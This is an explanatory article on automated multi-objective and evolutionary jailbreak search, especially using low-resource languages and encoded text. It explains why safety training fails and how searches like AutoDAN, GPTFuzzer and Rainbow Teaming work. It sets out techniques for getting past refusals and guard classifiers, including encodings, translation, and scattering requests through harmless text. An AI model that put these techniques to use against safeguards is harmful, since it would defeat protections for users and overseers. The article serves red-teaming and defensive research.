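# Automated multi-objective jailbreak search on low-resource languages and encoded text

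## Jailbreaks, safety training and rarely seen inputs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users wrote jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media. Researchers have since automated the work. A program proposes candidate inputs, sends them to the model, scores the replies and builds new candidates from the highest-scoring ones. In multi-objective search, the program keeps separate scores for each candidate, such as how often it succeeds and how fluent the replies are, instead of combining them into a single number.

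*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to encoded text. It classes both encoded text and low-resource languages as "long-tail" input, meaning input that is rare in a model's training data. Attackers could use the same search, but a developer who finds these inputs first, with the paper's system EvoJail or a similar one, can train or filter against them.

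### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. That text includes many languages, computer code, word puzzles and machine formats, and the model acquires some skill at all of them without anyone deciding to teach them. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant.

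*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) summarises the common method of safety training. People judge sample answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the chat model to score well on it. Some of the samples are responses to harmful requests, for which refusals score highly. Staff then try to break the trained model (red-teaming), and the developer patches the flaws they find.

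*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a different reward, which penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help, including indirect help. A model can therefore answer the harmless part of a borderline question instead of refusing all of it. This complicates measurement, since a reply may now be neither a refusal nor a jailbreak.

Other layers surround the trained model. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The system prompt can have a large effect. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful single requests with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site.

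Guard classifiers are another layer of protection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for help with a restricted task or when the model produces harmful output. When a classifier flags a biology question, Fable 5 passes the question to a less capable model.

A guard can be an input classifier, which reads the user's message, or an output classifier, which reads the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past the two together by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in wording that made sense only alongside the question. To counter this, they use an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation as the model writes it. They also use probes, which are simple functions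 of the chat model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text). Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In their final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. The system flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds a slower layer, offline detection, which runs after the conversation is over. A jailbreak that works on a bare model may therefore fail against the product built on it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers set during training) and differ only in the safeguards around them, so a success rate means little without knowing which configuration the tester attacked.

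### What an attacker can see and change

Most work in this field assumes black-box access, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines as follows. The attacker starts with a request P that the model should refuse and submits a modified version P′ through a chat interface. The attacker may use the reply to choose the next P′, but cannot see the weights or training data, edit the system prompt, or rewrite earlier messages.

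An attacker without the weights cannot calculate which change to the input would help, and has to find out by trying. Evolutionary methods suit this setting because they need only a score for each attempt. The number of queries also becomes a constraint. A search that tries 20 candidates in each of 10 rounds, testing each on 50 requests, sends 10,000 messages, and a provider may well notice an account that sends that many.

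Tests are based on different assumptions about how much an attacker can do. In one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic lets an automated attacker make 400 calls, tells it when a safeguard has blocked it, and allows it to rewind the conversation and try another route. These assumptions don't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download, inspect and retrain them.

### Counting successes

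The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the reply as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person or another model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, write it as an average:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ V(reply to request i)

where N is the number of requests and V is 1 if the reply contains harmful content and 0 otherwise.

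Nearly all the difficulty lies in V. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests and gets 50 replies that engage with the request, 120 refusals and 30 that make no sense. The success rate is 25%, but it rises to 29% if the tester excludes the nonsensical replies, even though the model hasn't changed. Wei and colleagues labelled unclear replies separately, but counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it satisfied at least half as many points of a marking scheme as the unguarded model's answer did.

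Model judges are cheap, but they are least dependable on replies that give a warning and then supply part of the harmful instructions anyway. Government AI safety institutes compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, concluded that people still had to check its work. The models under test gave such mixed replies in several languages.

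Testers can also raise the success rate by allowing several attempts. If three variants of a request each succeed 10% of the time, independently, at least one succeeds 27% of the time. Some published figures are calculated this way.

Perplexity is the other number that recurs in this literature. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t, given the tokens before it))

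with T the number of tokens. If the scoring model gives every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5; at one in a thousand it is 1,000. Fluent text scores low, but only for a scoring model that knows the language, and a good sentence in Zulu may look like noise to a model that has read mainly English. It also matters which text the tester scores. Some defences measure the incoming prompt and block it if the perplexity is too high, whereas Hong and colleagues measure the reply.

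### Languages, encodings and encryption

Papers on jailbreaks often group together three kinds of text that have little in common. A low-resource language is a natural language with little digital text, often defined as one that makes up less than 0.1% of the Common Crawl web archive. Its speakers read it easily, and no mechanical rule can translate it into English.

An encoding rewrites text by a fixed rule that anyone can reverse. Morse code is one, and so is Base64, which computers use to send arbitrary data as printable characters. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet turns "library" into "mjcsbsz", and moving the letters back recovers the word.

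Encryption in the strict sense needs a secret key, and knowing the method does not help a reader who lacks the key. The letter shift is technically a cipher whose key is the size of the shift, but a reader can try all 25 possible shifts, so in practice it behaves like an encoding.

Maskey and colleagues tested five 2024-generation models on nine methods of encoding or encrypting text, scoring how well each model recovered the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on the letter shift and 0.98 on Morse code. No model scored above 0.07 on AES or RSA, two modern encryption standards. A stronger model might solve more of the old ciphers by analysis, but AES was designed to resist anyone without the key, however skilled.

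Hong and colleagues use the term "encryption" throughout, but "encoding" is a better word for nearly all the attacks in this literature. Their printed example only reorders words, and their method gives the target model the decoding rule along with the text. An attacker needs the model to understand the request, and a key placed in the prompt would also be available to every guard that reads the prompt.

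### Two ways in which safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, one of which they called competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. If the user asks for a reply that opens with cheerful agreement, an instruction-following model tends to write that opening, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. On 32 harmful requests, this method worked against GPT-4 22% of the time. When the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!", the success rate fell to 6%.

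The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is the one relevant to rare inputs. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to handle some kinds of text without being trained to refuse harmful requests written in them.

Suppose a bookseller wants an assistant that never gives away the ending of a detective novel. Its engineers collect two thousand requests for endings, all in ordinary English, and train the model to decline every one. The model has already learned the plots, and it learned to read Pig Latin in pretraining. A customer then asks in Pig Latin who killed the colonel. If the model has learned something like "decline when the customer wants the ending", it declines. If it has learned something closer to "decline when English sentences of this sort arrive", it decodes the question and names the killer. Both rules fit all two thousand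 examples, so the training data don't determine which one the model learns.

The best evidence for this account in *Jailbroken* comes from comparing how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 responded to requests in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow them, with 91% of its replies unclear and 3% jailbreaks. GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%. The more capable model was more vulnerable, as mismatched generalization predicts.

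However, the 34% comes from prompts that encoded the request and also asked for the answer in Base64. When only the request was encoded, the figure was 9%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the encoded beginning of a reply steers what follows, as a cheerful opening does, so some of the effect may come from competing objectives. They also had no access to the training data of the models they tested, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

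Developers can fix a particular weakness once they know about it. Later in 2023, Yong and colleagues tried the Base64 attack on a newer version of GPT-4 with a different set of 520 requests. It succeeded on only 0.19% of them, and they suspected that OpenAI had added protection against it. But the number of possible encodings is practically unlimited, and each new skill a model gains may let attackers use more of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

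### Is "long-tail" a useful term?

The word comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution holds its many rare cases. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, already used it to group ciphers, low-resource languages and personal encodings, but this grouping leaves open which data the input is rare in. Another survey, *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), ties the term to areas where safety training is limited. For example, if a model can follow instructions in Base64, its pretraining data presumably contained plenty of Base64 and its refusal examples almost none.

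An input that is rare in both pretraining and safety training is often no use to an attacker. Maskey and colleagues found that models failed on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but seldom occurs in pretraining text and also increases the number of tokens. In tests by Yong and colleagues, two thirds of GPT-4's replies to requests in Hmong were unclear, compared with 30% in Zulu. The dangerous inputs seem to be those familiar enough for the model to understand but unfamiliar enough that it refuses less reliably.

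The term is also hard to apply to some languages. Hausa is a rare input for a model even though it has tens of millions of speakers, because there is comparatively little Hausa text on the web. Resource labels also vary between authors. Yong and colleagues classify Hindi as high-resource, while *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) includes work on Hindi in its review of methods for low-resource languages.

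A Hindi sentence typed in Latin letters is harder to classify. The language may be well covered in training, but the spelling much less so. It is also not an encoding in the strict sense, because people romanize the same word in different ways and the original spelling cannot always be recovered. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) sensibly treats a language's resource level and the use of non-standard forms separately.

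The word-order puzzle "nine at opens library the" consists of common words in a strange order. Whether it counts as long-tail depends on if one looks at words, at sentences or at the genre of scrambled-sentence puzzles, which pretraining data surely contains.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether an input is rare in a model's training data, because the leading developers do not publish that data. Researchers instead infer that an input is rare from its appearance, or from the model's failure to refuse it. The second inference is circular if rarity is also supposed to explain the failure.

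### Who is exposed

Attackers do not need to speak the language they use, because machine translation can turn an English request into Zulu and the answer back into English. When Yong and colleagues ran their tests, Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two cents per thousand characters.

Weaker safeguards in low-resource languages also put ordinary users at risk, since most people who write to a chat model in Zulu or Hausa are not attacking it. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. They also point out that mixing languages within a sentence, which jailbreak papers describe as an attack, is ordinary speech in much of Africa. A filter that treats mixed or unusual text as suspicious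 would affect these speakers most.

Published safety figures provide little information about how models handle low-resource languages. For example, the rates Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests come from tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

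## Optimising several objectives at once

A tester who wants to look beyond a short list of languages and ciphers needs a way to decide what to try next. One option is an evolutionary algorithm, a method engineers used long before chat models existed. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, mention antennas designed this way that NASA flew in space.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

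The algorithm starts with a population, which is a set of candidate solutions, often random ones. It evaluates each candidate to get a score, called its fitness. It then selects parents, usually favouring the fitter candidates, and produces offspring from them by variation, which may be mutation, a random change to one candidate, or crossover, which combines parts of two. The algorithm evaluates the offspring, decides which candidates survive into the next generation, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

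Suppose the task is to find a short route through 20 towns. Each candidate is an order for visiting the towns, and shorter routes have higher fitness. Mutation might swap two towns. Crossover might take the first eight towns from one route and add the remaining twelve in the order they appear in another. If short routes tend to share features, their offspring will be better than random guesses, even though the algorithm uses no map or theory of what makes a route short.

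Mouret and Clune explain that most methods of this kind assume that random changes to good solutions lead to better ones. On some problems, every small change to a good candidate makes it worse, and the search can reach a much better one only by going through bad ones. The search then gets stuck at a local optimum. A varied population helps because some members may start from more promising places.

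### Comparing candidates on two scores

It is easy to tell which of two candidates is better when there is one objective, but it may not be when there are two. Suppose a tester scores five ways of rewriting requests, A to E, on two measures and wants both to be low. One is the failure rate, the share of requests for which the rewriting does not produce a jailbreak. The other is the perplexity of the model's replies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The figures are invented.

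| Candidate | Failure rate | Perplexity | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | none | first |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | none | first |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | B | second |
| D | 0.7 | 0.1 | none | first |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | A, B, C, D | third |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C because it fails less often and gives more fluent replies. A fails less often than C but has higher perplexity, so it does not dominate C. No candidate dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another always improves one score and worsens the other.

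The Pareto front of a problem contains the best trade-offs among all possible candidates. A search tests only some of those candidates, so the front it finds is an approximation, and another round may replace any part of it.

### NSGA-II

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) turned these comparisons into a selection rule in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Their algorithm, NSGA-II (the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm), is still the best-known and most frequently used of its kind, according to Ishibuchi and Pang (2025) in *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts*.

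NSGA-II first sorts the candidates into fronts. For each candidate, the algorithm counts how many others dominate it and lists the ones it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. For each candidate in that front, the algorithm subtracts one from the count of every candidate on its list. Those whose counts fall to zero form the second front, and the process repeats for later fronts. In the example, C starts with a count of 1 and E with a count of 4. Processing the first front, A, B and D, lowers C's count to 0 and E's to 1, so C forms the second front and E the third.

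The algorithm chooses between candidates on the same front by their crowding distance. For each objective, it sorts the front by that objective, measures the gap between each candidate's two neighbours, and divides the gap by the objective's range. A candidate's crowding distance is the sum of these normalised gaps. The candidates at the two ends of each ordering get an infinite distance, so the algorithm prefers them to the candidates in between.

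Suppose the search finds another candidate, F, at (0.3, 0.5), between A and B on the first front. Using the range of each objective on that front, which is 0.5 for both, the distances are:

F: (0.4 − 0.2)/0.5 + (0.6 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.0

B: (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5 + (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.6

If there is room for only three of the four, F drops out, because its neighbours are closer.

In each generation, NSGA-II produces as many offspring as there are parents and pools the two groups. It fills the next generation with the first front, then the second, and so on until a front doesn't fit. It fills the remaining places with the least crowded candidates from that front. Because parents compete with their offspring, the algorithm does not lose a good candidate merely because the next generation is worse. This property is called elitism.

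Elitism is less helpful when the scores are noisy. If a candidate's true failure rate is 40%, a test on 50 requests has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the gap between B and C could easily be due to chance. A parent that scored well by chance may survive for many generations unless the search tests it again.

NSGA-II calculates all crowding distances once and then deletes the candidates with the smallest ones, although each deletion changes the distances of neighbouring candidates. It may therefore delete a whole cluster instead of thinning it. *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (2025) cites earlier proofs that this can leave very large gaps on the front, and that recalculating the distances after each deletion solves the problem.

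On a front with two objectives, sorting candidates by one also sorts them by the other in reverse, so neighbours on one axis are neighbours on the other. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) explains that this no longer holds with three or more objectives, where a candidate can have a crowding distance of zero without being close to any other. NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II, instead spreads candidates around predefined reference points. Ishibuchi and Pang nevertheless cite comparisons in which NSGA-II often outperformed newer algorithms on real applications, despite doing badly on artificial test problems.

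Text is discrete, but most research on how these algorithms scale concerns continuous problems. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, compared NSGA-II and two other established algorithms with a very simple one, SEMO, on four discrete problems. SEMO keeps every non-dominated candidate it has found, picks one at random and mutates it. It beat all three on routes through 100 cities. As the problems grew, it improved more slowly than the others, largely because it had no crossover. Adding crossover generally made it faster but could leave it with a less varied set of solutions.

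These results don't settle which algorithm suits a jailbreak search. Tang and colleagues' smaller budget was 100,000 evaluations, whereas a search with 20 candidates in each of 10 rounds uses 200. With so few evaluations, the starting candidates and the ways of varying them may matter more than the selection rule.

### Adding the objectives together

A simpler approach is to combine the objectives into one weighted score and minimise that:

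score = w × failure rate + (1 − w) × perplexity

With equal weights, B has the best score at 0.35, followed by A and D at 0.40, C at 0.50 and E at 0.85. A becomes the best option if w rises to 0.8, and D does if w falls to 0.2. As long as every weight is positive, the best-scoring option is always on the Pareto front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates this standard theorem.

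However, the tester has to choose the weights before seeing the available trade-offs, and the effect of a weight depends on the units. Suppose the perplexities of A, B and D were 60, 30 and 10 before rescaling. If the tester used those raw numbers with equal weights, D would get the best score and the failure rate would hardly affect the result. Each run also gives only one answer. Deb and colleagues point out that a tester who wants several must run the method many times and hope that it finds a different one each time.

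A weighted sum cannot find some points on the front, whatever the weights. If B were at (0.5, 0.4), neither A nor D would dominate it, so it would still be on the front. Its weighted score would be 0.4 + 0.1w, compared with 0.6 − 0.4w for A and 0.1 + 0.6w for D. At w = 0.5, A and D both beat it, with scores of 0.40 against 0.45, and at any other weight one of them beats it by more. This happens because the new point lies on the wrong side of the straight line from A to D, and a weighted sum can only find points where a straight line touches the edge of the set.

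Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested the weighted sum on two artificial fronts, using 99 weights on each. It found compromises on the front that curved towards the ideal point. On the front that bulged away from that point, every weight led to one of the two ends, even though there was a balanced compromise at about (0.56, 0.56).

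Frommann also tested formulas that combine the objectives into a single score without this limitation. One scores a candidate mainly by its worst weighted objective instead of the sum. With equal weights, its main term is 0.25 for the compromise at (0.5, 0.4), 0.30 for A and 0.35 for D. Lower is better, so this formula picks the compromise.

Someone also has to choose a candidate from the front, as Frommann notes. A single score may be enough for an attacker who needs one prompt that works, but the front is more useful to a developer who wants to know how a model's failures vary.

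### Measuring a whole set with hypervolume

Researchers usually compare two searches by measuring the hypervolume of the set of candidates each one produces. Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set dominates, bounded by a fixed reference point worse than all the candidates. It is an area with two objectives and a volume with three.

Take (1, 1) as the reference point for the example. The region that A, B and D dominate is a staircase, which divides into vertical strips:

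- from 0.2 to 0.4 on the failure-rate axis, A sets the height: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- from 0.4 to 0.7, B sets it: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- from 0.7 to 1, D sets it: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The total is 0.56. C and E add nothing because the others already dominate everything C and E dominate. B alone scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The measure therefore rewards a varied set. D raises the total by 0.06 even though its failure rate is 70%, whereas F, which lies close to A and B, would raise it by only 0.01. A method that returns many candidates has an advantage over one that returns a single prompt, and this advantage may have little to do with the quality of its best prompt.

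Some algorithms use hypervolume to select candidates. SMS-EMOA, one of the methods Tang and colleagues tested, removes the candidate that contributes least to it. In the example, A contributes 0.08, B 0.09 and D 0.06, so with room for two, SMS-EMOA would drop D. NSGA-II also favours variety but measures it differently. It would keep A and D because they are at the ends, and drop B, the balanced candidate.

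The measure is popular largely because of a property that *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) calls strict monotonicity. If every candidate in one set is matched or dominated by a candidate in a second set, and the reverse is not true, the second set has the larger hypervolume. But a set can have the larger hypervolume without meeting this condition. For example, A and D together score 0.47 and B scores 0.42, but neither A nor D dominates B.

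When neither set is clearly better, the choice of reference point can decide the result. With a reference point of (0.8, 0.7) instead of (1, 1), A and D together score 0.11 and B scores 0.16, so the order reverses. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, where one set leads by 44 to 40 from one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 from another. A common rule is to place the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front. Tang and colleagues could not use this rule because the solutions from their weaker algorithms all fell outside the region it covers and scored zero. They set the point from a random sample of solutions instead.

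Scaling can also affect the ranking. If a researcher multiplies one objective by a constant and moves the reference point to match, all the areas change in proportion and the ranking stays the same, which is why Guerreiro and colleagues call the measure "scaling independent". But perplexity has no natural maximum, so a researcher who wants it to run from 0 to 1 has to choose a ceiling. With raw perplexities of 60, 30 and 10, a ceiling of 100 gives the figures in the example, while a ceiling of 1,000 gives 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Measured from (1, 1), A alone would then score 0.75 and all three together 0.78. Fluency would barely affect the result, and A would score more than B, where under the old ceiling it scored less.

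*Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) shows that stretching a scale unevenly can also reverse a hypervolume comparison, even though the Pareto front keeps the same members. In the example, A and B together score 0.50, and B and D together score 0.48. If the researcher replaces each perplexity with its square root, the scores become 0.32 and 0.34. Perplexity is the exponential of an average, and a researcher could just as reasonably have used the average. Hypervolumes from two papers, including those reported for EvoJail, are comparable only if the objectives, ceilings and reference points are the same.

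### Keeping the best of each kind

Candidates on a Pareto front have different scores but may otherwise be nearly identical. Suppose A, B and D are on the front and all reorder the words of a request, while C, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and E, which uses Morse code, are not. A developer who looked only at the front would see three versions of one method and would not learn that the letter shift works on half the requests and Morse code on a tenth.

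Quality-diversity algorithms address this by keeping an archive of different kinds of candidate. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced. The user chooses one performance measure and a few features that define kinds, then divides the range of features into cells. For robots, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, varies the candidate in it, and finds the offspring's cell. The offspring takes that cell if it is empty or if the occupant performs worse. A tall, heavy robot therefore competes only with other tall, heavy robots, and stays in the archive even if every light robot is faster.

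If MAP-Elites used type of encoding as the feature and failure rate as the measure, it would keep A, C and E from the example. It would discard B and D because A is in the same cell and fails less often. Unlike the Pareto front, MAP-Elites does not show the trade-off between success and fluency, but it keeps a record of each kind of weakness.

A search can also do both. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) describes a multi-objective version of MAP-Elites that keeps a separate Pareto front in each cell. The usual score for such an archive is the sum of its cells' hypervolumes. Here the score would be 0.83, with 0.56 from word reordering, 0.25 from the letter shift and 0.02 from Morse code. The total depends on how finely the user divides the cells, so it is no easier to compare across studies than hypervolume itself.

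The user also has to know in advance which features matter. An archive organised only by encoding, for example, could fill up with nothing but English prompts. Janmohamed and Cully developed a version that can learn the features from data, but they tested it on simulated robots, not text.

Empty cells are hard to interpret. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no candidate of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. Similarly, if the best Morse code prompt in an archive rarely works, the model may resist Morse code well, or the search may have made too few attempts with it.

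## Evolutionary methods for finding jailbreak prompts

Published jailbreak searches differ in what they vary, how they score candidates and which candidates they keep. The earliest looked for one prompt that worked, while most later ones collect many, on the theory that a developer learns more from many kinds of failure than from one.

### Evolving prompts and templates

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) evolves a separate prompt for each harmful request. It starts from a user-written jailbreak, which a language model rewords many times to make a population. The search then recombines sentences and swaps words. A candidate scores well if the target model assigns a high probability to a reply that opens by agreeing to the request. This score requires the model's output probabilities, so AutoDAN cannot run against a model behind an ordinary chat interface, although an attacker can try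 the finished prompts there. The search stops once the reply contains no refusal phrase, and it returns only the highest-scoring prompt.

Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN's prompts were more fluent than those of GCG, an earlier attack that uses a model's gradients to choose tokens and tends to produce gibberish. Against Llama 2, GCG's prompts had an average perplexity of about 1,028 and AutoDAN's about 54. A filter that blocked high-perplexity prompts cut GCG's success rate from 45% to zero and left AutoDAN's at 61%. Perplexity is not one of AutoDAN's objectives, but its prompts are fluent because it starts with fluent text and has a language model reword it.

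Those two choices also explain much of the success rate. On Llama 2, a basic genetic algorithm that began with a generic prompt succeeded on 27% of requests. Starting from the hand-written jailbreak instead raised this to 42%. Adding rewording by a language model raised it to 56%, and adding a separate search over individual words raised it to 61%. The hand-written jailbreak succeeded on only 2% of requests without search.

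Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, evolve prompt templates that have a gap where a tester can insert any question. The approach is based on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs until something breaks. The search begins with 77 human-written templates. In each round, a language model rewrites one template or merges two, and the program sends the result to the target with a question in the gap. Templates that succeed join the pool, and those that fail are discarded. The program chooses the next parent by favouring templates that have often succeeded or have seldom been tried. It also gives less credit to templates many generations removed from the originals, so that the descendants of one template do not dominate the search. The method needs only black-box access.

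### Keeping a collection

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks, using a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. The program takes a prompt from one cell and has a language model rewrite it to suit another. A judge model then compares the target model's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply. A prompt found for one cell can therefore help the search in others. Versions that changed prompts only within their own cell, or wrote each one from scratch, did worse.

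Each cell in Rainbow Teaming holds one prompt. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt whose reply the judge rates as unsafe with a probability above 0.6. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) fills a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles, but it trains four small language models as attackers instead of evolving prompts directly. Each model specialises in some of the styles and receives a reward when the target's reply is unsafe and the attack matches the requested category and style.

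*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves combinations of choices, such as a persuasion strategy and an encoding, and a program turns each combination into a prompt. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encoding options (including plain text) and six ranges of prompt length. It is the only archive described here that has encoding as a dimension, and none has language as a dimension.

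Speciation forms groups of prompts during the search, whereas an archive is limited to categories its designer thought of. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), Shelar and Desell put similar prompts into the same "species", usually breed within a species, and stop breeding from a species that no longer improves. In a later paper, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), they tested whether the definition of "similar" and the rule for forming groups affect what such a search finds.

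*BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses NSGA-II to keep a Pareto front of prompts over two objectives. The first is the probability that the reply contains unsafe content, as estimated by the guard classifier Llama Guard 2. The second is the reply's relevance to the question, measured by the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

The main experiments were as follows.

| Study | Main targets | Budget | Judge | Headline result |
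|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, AutoDAN | Vicuna 7B, Guanaco 7B, Llama 2 7B | about 12 minutes per request on one GPU | refusal phrases, with a language model as a check | 98% of requests on Vicuna and Guanaco, 61% on Llama 2 |
| Yu and colleagues, GPTFuzzer | ChatGPT, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B | up to 500 queries per question on Llama 2 | fine-tuned classifier | over 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2 |
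| Samvelyan and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | 2,000 iterations | GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 92% to 98% of prompts in the archive |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues, BlackDAN | Llama 2 7B and other open models | about 2 minutes per request | refusal phrases and GPT-4 | 93% on Llama 2, using one objective |
| Dang and colleagues, RainbowPlus | ten open and two closed models | 400 iterations, ten candidates each | Llama Guard 3 | 81% of requests on average |
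| Wang, Xue and colleagues, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 training steps | Llama Guard 3, with GPT-4.1 for style | 96% to 98% of cells filled |
| Mitra | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Devstral | 30 candidates for 30 generations (20 for Devstral) | refusal phrases | best score from 0.4 (Claude) to 1.0 (Devstral) |
| Shelar and Desell, January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 generations, five runs | Perspective API, which rates toxicity | peak toxicity 0.73, against 0.47 without species |
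| Shelar and Desell, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,000 evaluations, ten runs | OpenAI's moderation model | median score of the top 50 prompts 0.63 to 0.80, against 0.60 without species |

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The percentages in the last column measure different things. Liu and colleagues report the share of 520 harmful requests from an existing benchmark that the model answered. Samvelyan and colleagues report a share of the prompts in their finished archive. Their search generated both the requests and the wording around them, so it could settle on requests the model was more likely to answer.

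They also tested the search on requests fixed in advance, using 100 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. The search produced ten prompts for each behaviour, and each prompt had four chances to succeed. Llama Guard classified 66 prompts as successful, covering 41 of the behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier found 8 successful prompts, covering 7 behaviours.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of search method. Yu and colleagues compared several judges on 1,540 replies they had labelled by hand. Matching refusal phrases, which several of these studies rely on, caught only 34% of the jailbreaks. GPT-4 caught 92% and their own classifier caught 94%, although the classifier had an advantage because it was trained on ChatGPT's replies to the same templates.

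A search can also exploit its judge's errors. If the program selects prompts because a classifier labels the replies unsafe, some of those labels will be wrong, and grading the results with the same classifier will not reveal the mistakes. Wang, Xue and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to search and to grade, while Dang and colleagues used a smaller version of it to search and a larger one to grade. Samvelyan and colleagues selected prompts with one model and measured success mainly with others. Even so, when they applied their method to cyberattack requests, the automated judge counted every prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

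RainbowPlus did much better on open models than on closed ones. Its 81% average combines about 94% on the ten open models with 17.5% on the two closed ones (29% on GPT-4o mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano). AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method, reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. Several of the open models had little resistance to begin with. Zephyr, for example, answered 66% of the harmful requests when asked directly.

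In their abstract, Dang and colleagues also report that RainbowPlus produced 10,418 prompts to Rainbow Teaming's 100 and had a success rate of 95.55% on the model Ministral 8B. The 100 is just the number of cells in the grid. The 95.55% comes from a variant that keeps only the best prompt in each cell. On the same questions, the full collection succeeded 87.4% of the time, still well above the 54.4% they measured for Rainbow Teaming.

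Results for the same method also vary between papers. Samvelyan and colleagues reported a 92% success rate for Rainbow Teaming on Llama 3 8B, but Dang and colleagues measured only 36% to 47% on Llama 3.1 8B. Besides targeting a different version of Llama, the later experiment used half as many iterations and rewrote prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. As with AutoDAN, the quality of the rewriting may matter more than the search algorithm.

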